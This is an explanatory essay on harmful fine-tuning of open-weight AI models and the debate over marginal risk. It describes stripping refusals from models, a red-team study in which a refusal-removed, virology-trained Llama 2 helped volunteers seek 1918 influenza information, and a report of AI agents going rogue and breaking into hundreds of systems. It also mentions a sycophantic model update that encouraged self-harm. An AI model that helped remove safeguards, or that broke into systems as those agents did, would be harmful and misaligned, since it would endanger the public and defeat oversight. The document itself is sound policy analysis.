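# Harmful fine-tuning of open AI models and the marginal risk debate

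## Open models, fine-tuning and the comparison with a search engine

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Users can train it further on material they choose, which is called fine-tuning. Most do this for ordinary purposes, such as making the model better at a minority language or at drafting medical notes. A few want help with fraud, computer intrusion or weapons, and training a model for these purposes is called harmful fine-tuning. The developer cannot reliably prevent it after releasing the model. How much this matters depends on what the same people could have done with a web search or another model, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about how to make that comparison.

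### Weights, and who holds them

A modern language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of differing strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Anyone who has the file of weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

Developers choose how much of a model to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, describes a range of options, from models that nobody outside the company can use, to models available through an app or programming interface, to models with downloadable weights, to releases that also include the training data and code. Here, a closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service. Open-weight models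 are often called "open source", but the term is loose because most such releases leave out the data and code, and some have licences that restrict use.

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can filter questions and answers, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the company sets the terms and can see the work. Developers can also publish filters alongside open weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filters off, and that nobody can monitor what happens next.

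The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on private disks remain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse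 that decision.

### How a model is made, and what fine-tuning changes

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a huge amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet, and its weights come to encode patterns in that material. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which is a large part of why a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The resulting model contains broad information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

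In the second stage, post-training, developers shape how the model answers. For example, human raters score its answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that scored well. Developers also use this stage to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe refusal training as a way to resist misuse even where a model already holds potentially dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so refusal training usually leaves that knowledge in place.

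Fine-tuning continues the training process on a much smaller scale. Someone takes the finished model and trains it further on a selected set of examples, adjusting its weights to fit them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. The resources needed depend heavily on the model's size. Fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues see the risk from those models as coming mainly from well-resourced groups. But Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly three-quarters of downloads. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known large models, has 671 billion parameters.

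Fine-tuning can change both which questions a model will answer and how good its answers are. These effects are easy to confuse, and a harmless example helps to distinguish them. Suppose technicians at a biscuit factory want a model that can diagnose faults in its tunnel ovens, which are all of one make.

The starting point is the *released version*, the model as its developer published it, with its safety training intact. When asked why biscuits along one edge of the oven belt come out pale, it lists sensible general causes, such as the burners, the airflow and the way the belt is loaded. It declines to explain how to keep the oven running with a safety cut-out disabled.

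A *refusal-removed version* is a model that someone has trained to stop refusing, without teaching it anything else. It will answer the question about the cut-out, but only from what it had already learned. If the pretraining material contained little about this make of oven, the answer may be vague or wrong. The model does no better than before on the pale biscuits.

A *domain-trained version* is a model trained further to perform better in one field. The factory might train its model on ten years of its own fault reports, each with the cause that an engineer eventually found. When asked about the pale edge, the model's first suggestion is now an airflow damper that tends to stick on these ovens. A factory has no reason to remove the model's refusals, but in the debate about misuse, a domain-trained version generally means a model that has lost its refusals and has also had extra training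 in a field where its skill could do harm.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, so the factory's model might start answering the question about the cut-out. The distinction still matters for experiments, because testing a version with its refusals removed gives some idea of what the release already contained but cannot settle how much a capable person could add.

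### Who fine-tunes open models

Many people fine-tune open models, mostly in public. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing open models, reported 13 million users, more than two million public models, and verified accounts at over 30% of the Fortune 500. Companies and hospitals can run an open model on their own machines and keep sensitive records there. Governments can fine-tune one on local data under their own law. Bengio and colleagues mention legal drafting and minority languages, which a large developer may have little commercial reason to serve. Hobbyists modify models too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) followed the download history of 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress models to make them cheaper to run, or adapt them for artistic use.

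The number of derived models is hard to establish because counts differ in what they include. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. In a later report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) published in August, is over 300,000. Some of these models are only repackaged copies. Lambert and Brand exclude copies repackaged for home use, as well as models with five downloads or fewer.

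Nobody has a direct count of the fine-tuned models made for harmful purposes, because a model file does not record its maker's intentions. The closest evidence is a survey of models altered to stop them refusing requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of these among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. Most adaptation therefore has nothing to do with removing safeguards, and removing them does not by itself show that the maker meant harm. But the figure does not measure use. It leaves out models that people keep private, and the models it includes averaged about 15,000 downloads each, on a site where around half of all models have fewer than 200, though a few popular models may account for much of that average. It seems that nearly all fine-tuning is legitimate and that the small remainder is not obscure.

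### What a search engine leaves to the person

Modified models are most often compared with an ordinary search engine, which returns documents that someone has already written. A technician with a faulty oven might find a manual for last decade's version, a forum thread and a manufacturer's bulletin. The technician still has to know what to search for, decide which page to believe, combine the manual with the bulletin, adapt the result to their own oven and do the repair.

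A language model can take over some of this. It can work from a badly phrased question, combine material from separate pages, tailor its answer to the details it is given and respond when its first suggestion fails. It cannot do the physical work, and its wrong answers can sound as fluent as its right ones, whereas a reader of web pages can at least see who wrote them.

Some of what the technician needs is *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people seldom write down, such as what a failing bearing sounds like or how to tell why an experiment went wrong. A search engine cannot return what nobody has written, and it takes experiments to find out how far a model trained largely on written material can fill the gap. Developers do test for this. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b's performance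 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk before releasing the model.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with some alternative, called the *baseline*. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as a systematic comparison of this sort, and give internet access without AI as an example of a baseline. "Without AI" has to be specified because search engines now show AI-written answers above their links.

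A claim of uplift means little without a stated baseline. In an invented example, 100 trainees each try to find the fault in an oven. With web search, 40 succeed, compared with 55 using the released model and 80 using the domain-trained model. The domain-trained model then has an uplift of 40 trainees over search and 25 over the released model, and both figures are correct. A version with refusals removed would presumably score about 55, because the released model already answers questions about ovens. On a task that the released model refuses, removing the refusals might look like a huge gain over the released model but still add very little for someone with a search engine.

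An experiment on industrial machinery comes close to the oven case. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, used multiple-choice questions about machine failures and the sensors that reveal them. One approach used no language model. It turned each answer option into a search query and scored the option by its similarity to correct and incorrect records from past questions. The other used a small open Qwen model, first with only the question, then with a few worked examples in the prompt, then after fine-tuning. Search by meaning beat search by keyword, and the fine-tuned model did substantially better than the same model with either kind of prompt. Fine-tuning therefore added skill in a narrow technical field, at least as measured by an exam. But that gain was over the unmodified model, so it doesn't establish a gain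 over search. The experiment also didn't test whether engineers would repair more machines with the model's help.

Experiments on dangerous subjects are also difficult because no responsible researcher will have volunteers build a weapon to see whether a model helps. Researchers instead use a *proxy test*, a harmless task that seems to require the same skills. Such tests are possible because much of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it has both good and harmful uses. For example, the laboratory technique behind a vaccine may also be useful to someone growing a pathogen. A proxy result is informative about the harmful task only to the extent that the two are hard for the same reasons, which is often the point in dispute. Bengio and colleagues also warn that test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

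Anyone who calls an open release safe or dangerous has decided, explicitly or not, whether to judge the model as published or what others can make of it, and what to compare it with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, but a developer might reply that it published only the original model and that other people made the modified versions. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The result can differ depending on which of these is the baseline.

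## The case for judging a release by the risk it adds

Supporters of the marginal risk view point out that showing a model can do something harmful doesn't show that its release leaves anyone worse off. By 2023, researchers had shown that language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens and write convincing scam emails, and some argued that releasing the weights of such models was dangerous. But the information about pathogens was already on the internet, and scammers could already write emails.

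*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), called the comparison with closed models and older technology "the critical question" and described the evidence on it as quite limited. Nine of the brief's ten authors then developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* with sixteen others, some of them from companies that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. "Marginal" here means "additional", as it does in economics, so a marginal risk can be very large.

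### The idea as a formula

Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors explain marginal risk in words, but it amounts to a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm in the world with the release − expected harm in the world without it

For any one kind of misuse, expected harm is roughly a product of four terms:

expected harm = number of actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage done by a success

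The actors are the people who could attempt the misuse. They decide whether to try based on their motives, the cost and their fear of getting caught, and their success depends on their skill, their materials and the defences they meet. Without the release, they would still have search engines, closed models and all earlier open models.

Suppose 1,000 scammers could try spear phishing, which means sending emails tailored to each recipient. Without the release of a new open model, 20% of them run a campaign in a given year, 10% of the campaigns succeed, and each success costs the victims £50,000. The expected harm is £1 million a year. With the release, the emails become easier to write, so 30% run a campaign. If nothing else changes, the expected harm rises to £1.5 million a year, and the marginal risk of the release is £500,000 a year.

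But suppose 28% of the scammers would have run a campaign with closed models anyway. The expected harm without the release is then £1.4 million, and the release adds only £100,000. The open model and its emails are the same in both cases, and only the scammers' alternatives differ.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for most of the real ones. A serious estimate would also need a separate calculation for each type of actor, because a state agency and a teenager don't have the same chance of success. The formula still helps identify which term a piece of evidence bears on. For example, an experiment in which a model writes a persuasive email provides some evidence about the effort an attempt takes, but very little about its chance of success.

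### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a misuse, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. The papers they tested against these steps include a 2023 study by Hazell, who argued that language models could greatly increase the scale of spear phishing.

The first step is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. Hazell did this clearly, describing scammers with little skill who plan the campaign themselves but leave the writing to a model.

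The second step is to establish how much of the harm already happens without open models. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no broader estimate of the damage that spear phishing does, so there is no baseline for measuring how much harm open models add.

Third, the assessor looks at existing defences. Email services filter out suspicious messages, and operating systems warn people about unsafe files. Kapoor and colleagues found little in Hazell's paper on how well these protections work.

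The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. For phishing, this might be evidence that emails written with an open model get past filters more often than emails people write themselves, or that an open model helps scammers more than a closed one does. Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of how open models would help anyone get around existing defences.

Closed models have a limited advantage over open ones in preventing phishing. A phishing email can read like ordinary marketing, because the harmful part is the link or attachment, which the model's developer may never see. A closed model that refused to write any persuasive, personalised email would turn away many honest customers. But the company running a closed model can monitor an account over time and may notice if it produces thousands of similar messages.

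The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Email providers might use the same open models to build better filters. In the invented example, if better filters cut the success rate from 10% to 7%, the expected harm with the release falls to £1.05 million, which is £50,000 more than without the release. Hazell did discuss defences that use AI, but not how robust they would be.

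The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. For phishing, these include whether existing defences would fail and whether writing the emails was ever an expensive part of the scam. Kapoor and colleagues found that Hazell had not examined these assumptions.

### What the survey of earlier studies found

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven papers in this way, one for each kind of misuse: spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material. They judged the analysis incomplete in six of them. The papers on spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence at the fourth step.

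In the disinformation paper, Musser estimated how much money a propagandist would save by generating posts with a model. But a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and avoid a platform's moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues thought those costs were likely to dwarf the cost of writing. The paper on biological weapons didn't compare the model with information on the internet. It also didn't examine whether someone could get the same help from a closed model by evading its safeguards or fine-tuning it.

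The one complete analysis concerned child sexual abuse material. Thiel and co-authors found that most of the computer-generated material they studied came from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and explained why existing defences would struggle with it.

The survey is small, and Kapoor and colleagues chose the papers themselves. They did not require the papers to have compared open models with anything else, so it isn't surprising that several had not. They note that an incomplete analysis can still be correct. They found that, for most kinds of misuse, the paper they examined had not demonstrated an added risk, but this does not show that the added risk was small.

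"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It rated the marginal risk as low for software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for this for years, defenders could use the same tools to fix flaws first, and the paper reported no known evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for this purpose maliciously. It rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, and there were already real victims.

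The first result, from February 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Its example was a flaw in a piece of code that both ChatGPT and Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, detected. It rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the most powerful open-weight models included Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that US officials were considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models. Someone who accepts the six steps would have to repeat them for models like these.

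### Where fine-tuning comes in

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: wider access, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw a model, the developer's inability to monitor its use, and greater customizability. They say that users can fine-tune away a model's safety training, and that this can also happen with closed models whose developers allow fine-tuning.

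Their case studies treat fine-tuning unevenly. It is central to the one on sexual images, because people had trained open models to produce pictures of specific individuals, which made the models more harmful than older tools. It plays no part in the one on security flaws, where they considered what existing models could do but not what a skilled group might achieve by training one on material about software vulnerabilities. On biological weapons, they criticised the earlier paper for not analysing whether current models were capable enough to become dangerous through fine-tuning on biological information. They said that such a danger would increase the marginal risk, but did not try to establish whether it existed.

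None of the six steps specifies which version of a model to assess, so an assessor could complete all six for the released version and learn little about a domain-trained one. But marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, and versions that people make from a model exist only if it is released. Any harm those versions do therefore counts toward the risk with the release. The risk without it has to include whatever harm the same people would have done by fine-tuning another open model. Properly calculated, marginal risk includes harmful fine-tuning, so a low estimate based only on the released version is incomplete by the framework's own standard.

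### Information and the other obstacles

Biological weapons are the hardest case for the marginal risk view because the potential damage is so great. Supporters of this view reply that a lack of information doesn't stop most people from making them; other obstacles do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. Its lead author worked at the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and its co-authors included Kapoor and Bommasani.

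They describe an attack as a chain of steps in which someone has to form the intention, settle on an idea, obtain the relevant biological data, turn the data into a living organism, grow and test it, and finally release it. Information helps mostly with the early stages. The later ones require materials, equipment, specialist training and considerable tacit knowledge, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Even the state-run Soviet weapons programme struggled to produce new strains of bacteria. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US Commerce Department agency, adds people's incentives and existing legal prohibitions to the factors that determine how much of a threat open models pose.

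In the formula, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose someone with a search engine has an 80% chance of finding the information they need but only a 1% chance of acquiring the practical skill. A model that raises the first chance to 100% increases the overall chance of success by a quarter, while one that raises the second to 2% doubles it.

The argument is therefore strong when a model only supplies information that is already easy to find. It is much weaker when a model can coach someone through laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that few studies had examined it. They note that OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but judged the risk limited because the model could not replace hands-on skill. A low chance of success is also not reassuring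 by itself if a single success could kill a great many people, since the formula multiplies the chance of success by the harm.

The authors concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk, partly because the few trials that compared them with an internet baseline had found no clear advantage. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and said that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Although their paper is often a source of reassurance about general-purpose models, they also recommended paying more attention to models built for biology, including language models fine-tuned to perform well at specific stages of the chain.

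### What openness is worth

The formula measures only harm. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't provide a way to weigh the benefits against the risks. A release with some marginal risk might still be worth making for its benefits, several of which they describe.

One benefit of open models is that they support research. Scientists need the weights for many kinds of work on how models function and fail. They also need a model to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments, and companies regularly retire closed models. Some studies require a model without the usual safeguards. For example, one group simulated how people behave on social media, including how they abuse each other, which most closed models would have refused to do.

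Another benefit is competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices for rented computing. A small company that couldn't afford this could still build a product on the finished weights. Companies that adapt their own models are also less likely to share the same faults than companies that all depend on one supplier. A third benefit is privacy, since organisations can keep confidential records in-house.

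The last is the spread of power. The developer of a closed model decides what it will do for everyone who uses it, whereas people with a model's weights can make other choices and keep using the model. In 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline under an export-control order, which Stanford HAI gives as an example of how quickly people can lose access. No one can recall an open model, which is a serious problem when someone misuses it but also protects ordinary users from this kind of interruption.

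Kapoor and colleagues qualify these benefits. Developers of open models usually don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve, and cheap access to weights doesn't change the fact that only a few companies supply the chips. Some research also requires the training data. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, made the same criticism in 2026 and described downloadable weights without the data as "open distribution". Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the size of the economic gains is largely undocumented, so the evidence is thin for the benefits as well as the risks.

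### From an argument to a policy

The 2023 brief had already applied the idea to regulation. It objected to making developers liable for whatever people do with modified versions of their models, because the developer of an open model has little control over this. It also criticized proposals to license models that take a great deal of computing power to train, because the best-documented harms came from image models, which take far less. It argued that some measures would work better if applied closer to where the harm happens.

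In October 2023, US President Biden ordered a report on large models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024. It adopted the marginal risk approach and set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. First, the risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. Second, it must be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines. Third, when a policy would restrict weights, the risk must go beyond what people can already do with available open models. Under the third condition, each open release raises the baseline for judging the next one.

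NTIA said that releasing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems are available. It also noted that someone who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version. The agency thought that training on specialised data might increase the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that fine-tuning might help cyberattackers, especially those who operate often enough to have plenty of their own data.

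It nevertheless found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. It suggested tracking how long open models took to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, since this could give some warning of what open models would soon be able to do. A fact sheet published with the report (NTIA, 2024) mentioned limits on access to physical materials as a possible response to biological risks, which fits the view that information isn't the main obstacle.

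The report has two weaknesses that matter for modified models. First, it left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although these are the cheapest to fine-tune and the most widely downloaded, and NTIA noted that people were making abusive sexual images with models well below that size. Second, NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. A restriction could not recall the copies already made, so waiting for evidence works only if tests on closed models, or on open models before release, provide it early enough.

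### What the same researchers have said since

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the 2024 framework, have since put more weight on defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks. For phishing, that would mean better email filters and payment checks, which work whether the scammer used an open model, a closed one or none.

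In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions", such as trying to stop the spread of AI models. They expect such measures to be more burdensome and less effective than resilience, because the measures depend on a single point of control. The argument for leaving open models alone therefore depends partly on governments building defences, which they may not do.

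Bommasani, Klyman and Longpre, three other members of the group that wrote the 2024 framework, have since co-written a paper with Casper and colleagues on unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Elizabeth Seger, whose earlier work on cyberattacks was one of the analyses the group had judged incomplete, is also a co-author. The co-authors call for openness about research methods and safety tests as well as weights.

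Industry has adopted a simpler version of the case. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI soon added their names. Anthropic did not sign and published its own statement. In it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the company warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

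The signatories, many of whom profit from the spread of open models, admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This test is narrower than marginal risk, which also covers harm that is likely but hasn't happened yet, and the difference matters considerably when nobody can recall the model.

Both tests depend on someone gathering the evidence, and few developers publish much of it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the safety testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026, using a set of evaluation practices its authors had proposed for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all of them, and most met none. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this paper and the biorisk paper.

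## The case for judging a model by what it can be turned into

A developer that tests only the released version of an open-weight model learns how it behaves for people who don't modify it. Someone set on misusing the model can alter it so that it never refuses, or download a copy that somebody else has altered in this way. Critics therefore think that such tests, even if accurate, examine the wrong version, because the most worrying users will run a modified one.

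These users don't even need to know how to modify a model, because they can choose from thousands that others have already modified. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Casper puts the number of open models with deliberately removed safeguards at about 7,000. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 11,598, presumably because it used different criteria.

The released version also becomes a worse guide to a model's risk over time. Developers test a model in the weeks before release, but its weights stay in circulation for years, and people will keep finding better and cheaper ways to train them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so designs meant to resist modification can only make it harder. They conclude that a realistic estimate of an open model's risk requires testing modified versions.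 A developer can do this before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, but the result is a minimum estimate of the risk, since someone may later modify the model more effectively.

For some purposes, the released version is still the right one to test. A patient seeking medical advice will use that version, as will a curious teenager who gives up at the first refusal. The objection concerns people determined enough to modify the model. It is compatible with marginal risk, which, when properly calculated, already includes harm from modified versions.

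### What a modified model can offer beyond search results

Most obviously, a modified model answers questions that the original would refuse, such as the biscuit factory's question about the safety cut-out. This is access rather than new capability, because the modification adds no knowledge. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, similarly distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine how much of that help it gives.

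Released models comply with some harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. The same article reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of models' responses to requests for help preparing terrorist activity gave meaningful uplift despite the guardrails. Removing refusals from such models would help an attacker less than if the models always refused.

A model's willingness to answer matters because it lets people use the model for things a search engine can't do. Willingness is no advantage in itself, since a search engine will also return a page about safety cut-outs if there is one.

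One of these is fitting knowledge to a particular person's problem, such as the pale biscuits at the factory. This is a new capability compared with search results. The released version already does it for any question it will answer, so the gain over that version is mostly access. Further training in the relevant field can then improve the advice, and that improvement is new compared with either.

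Models can also act through tools. A model connected to other software can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, whereas a person using a search engine has to do all of this themselves. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents belonging to four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went rogue and broke into hundreds of company and government systems. Nobody had to modify an open model for this to happen. But Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, so people will probably soon be able to download models with similar abilities and use them however they like. Here too, modification mostly provides access to skills that the developer trained for ordinary work, though extra training might make the model more reliable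 at one kind of task.

Finally, a model can produce something new that no search could return, such as a working program, a picture or a letter to one named person. The harm these add depends on how hard they were to make by other means, so a fake photograph may add more than a scam email. Fine-tuning can add capabilities of this kind, as it did when people trained image models to depict specific individuals.

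Whether a modified model provides a new capability therefore depends on the starting point. Tailored advice, action through tools and newly made objects are all new to a person who has only a search engine. From the developer's point of view, the model already had most of these capabilities at release, and only training on further material adds to them.

### One test with four answers

This example uses invented scores to show how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose researchers write a harmless proxy test with 100 questions about why a baker's yeast culture failed to grow. The released model refuses many of them because they are worded like questions about dangerous organisms. Six groups of volunteers take the test. Every group can search the web, and five also have a model.

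| What the group has | Average score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Web search alone | 20 |
| The released version | 22 |
| The refusal-removed version | 40 |
| The domain-trained version | 46 |
| The best rival open model, as released | 38 |
| The same rival after equal modification | 45 |

The developer might compare the released version with web search and report that its model adds 2 points (22 − 20). A critic who compares the domain-trained version with web search will report 26 (46 − 20). The domain-trained version adds 8 points over the rival model as released (46 − 38), but only 1 over the rival after the same modification (46 − 45). All four figures are correct, and each could be reported as the "added risk" of the same model.

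If the argument about determined users is right, the 2-point figure is of little use, because it measures what people gain from a version that such users would avoid. The 26-point figure is the relevant one if a search engine really is the only alternative. If the rival model is already available, the 8-point figure is flawed too, because it depends on the assumption that someone would modify the new model but would have left the old one as it was. Comparing the two models with both modified gives a difference of 1 point.

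Testing modified versions therefore doesn't always make a release look worse. Here it raises the estimate from 2 points to 26 when the baseline is search, but lowers it from 8 to 1 when the baseline is another open model modified in the same way. Someone who cares about the total possible harm, rather than the addition, won't be reassured by the 1-point difference, because the total is 46.

Modification raised the score by 24 points, from 22 to 46. Removing refusals accounted for three-quarters of the gain, or 18 points (40 − 22), and the skill added by training in the field accounted for the other 6 (46 − 40). This split depends on removing the refusals first. If the developer had trained the model on yeast while leaving its refusals in place, the extra skill would have shown up only on the questions it did not refuse, and the training might have seemed to add almost nothing.

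The two parts call for different evidence. A developer can easily estimate the 18 points by switching off its own model's refusals and running the test again. The 6 points depend on how good the extra training was, and a better-funded group might have gained 15. Test scores also don't measure harm directly. A gain of 26 points may change nothing if the person still has no laboratory.

### Cheaper training, more people

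*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) is the best early statement of why modification might increase harm. It describes two ways in which research trends were making fine-tuning cheaper.

Some research reduces the total cost of fine-tuning. One technique cut by a factor of about 10,000 the number of values that had to change when its inventors applied it to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, apparently without loss of performance. Other work helps people share the cost, by spreading training over ordinary computers in many places or by combining models that different people trained separately. For example, researchers have combined a model trained in a language with a model trained for a task, and the result could do the task in that language.

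Chan and colleagues consider how this would affect misuse by small groups that already want to carry out a chemical attack. How much such a group hopes to gain depends on its motives, not on the price of fine-tuning. But a model that can coach the group through the work makes an attempt easier. Groups differ in their means and motives, and some will be close to the point where an attempt seems worthwhile, so making it easier should lead a few of them to try. In the formula for expected harm, that raises the chance that each actor tries, and perhaps also the chance that an attempt succeeds.

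They said that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for such an attack, and that the argument applied better to later models. They also distinguished a model's willingness to help from its skill. Removing safeguards looked extremely cheap and needed no data that was hard to find. Adding dangerous capability was much less certain, because it depended on whether suitable training material existed for the field, and some of the necessary know-how might be tacit and absent from the internet. The invented split of 18 points to 6 follows the same pattern, but their paper gives no ratio.

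Cost sharing also worried them because if loose groups of contributors, some of them anonymous, can build capable models together, many more models will need testing for dangerous abilities. These tests can require outside experts and a lot of time and money, and it is hard to see who would make an anonymous group pay for them. Most of these contributors would have legitimate aims, but nobody could check them all.

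Chan and colleagues also answered an objection still made by defenders of open release, that computing keeps getting cheaper and everyone will eventually be able to train such a model from scratch. They assumed that the reported $100 million cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would halve every nine months, a rate that other researchers had measured in image recognition. At that rate, the cost would fall to $1,000 after between 16 and 17 halvings, or about 12 years. They thought a society could use those years to prepare, for instance by developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

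The figure depends heavily on the budget. A group able to spend $1 million would need to wait for fewer than seven halvings, or about five years. In practice, the wait for a capable model has been much shorter than either figure because other developers release open models of similar ability. These releases weaken the case for withholding any single model, but they support the rest of the argument because they make fine-tuning someone else's weights a far easier route to a dangerous model than building one.

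### An early experiment without a search-only group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tried to demonstrate the danger directly in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Over one to three hours, the participants played would-be terrorists who wanted to know whether they could obtain the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because widespread immunity to its descendants makes it unlikely to cause another severe pandemic.

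Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 side by side and searched the web as needed. One was the released version. Outside developers had trained the other to stop refusing, and the researchers had then trained it further on published virology papers. Participants were told to be openly malicious in every request, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely.

The released version almost always refused, and the modified version nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the modified version much more helpful. None gathered everything on the researchers' checklist of necessary information, although one came very close. The modified version also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. When the researchers asked the modified version about checklist items that participants had missed, it could supply the answers.

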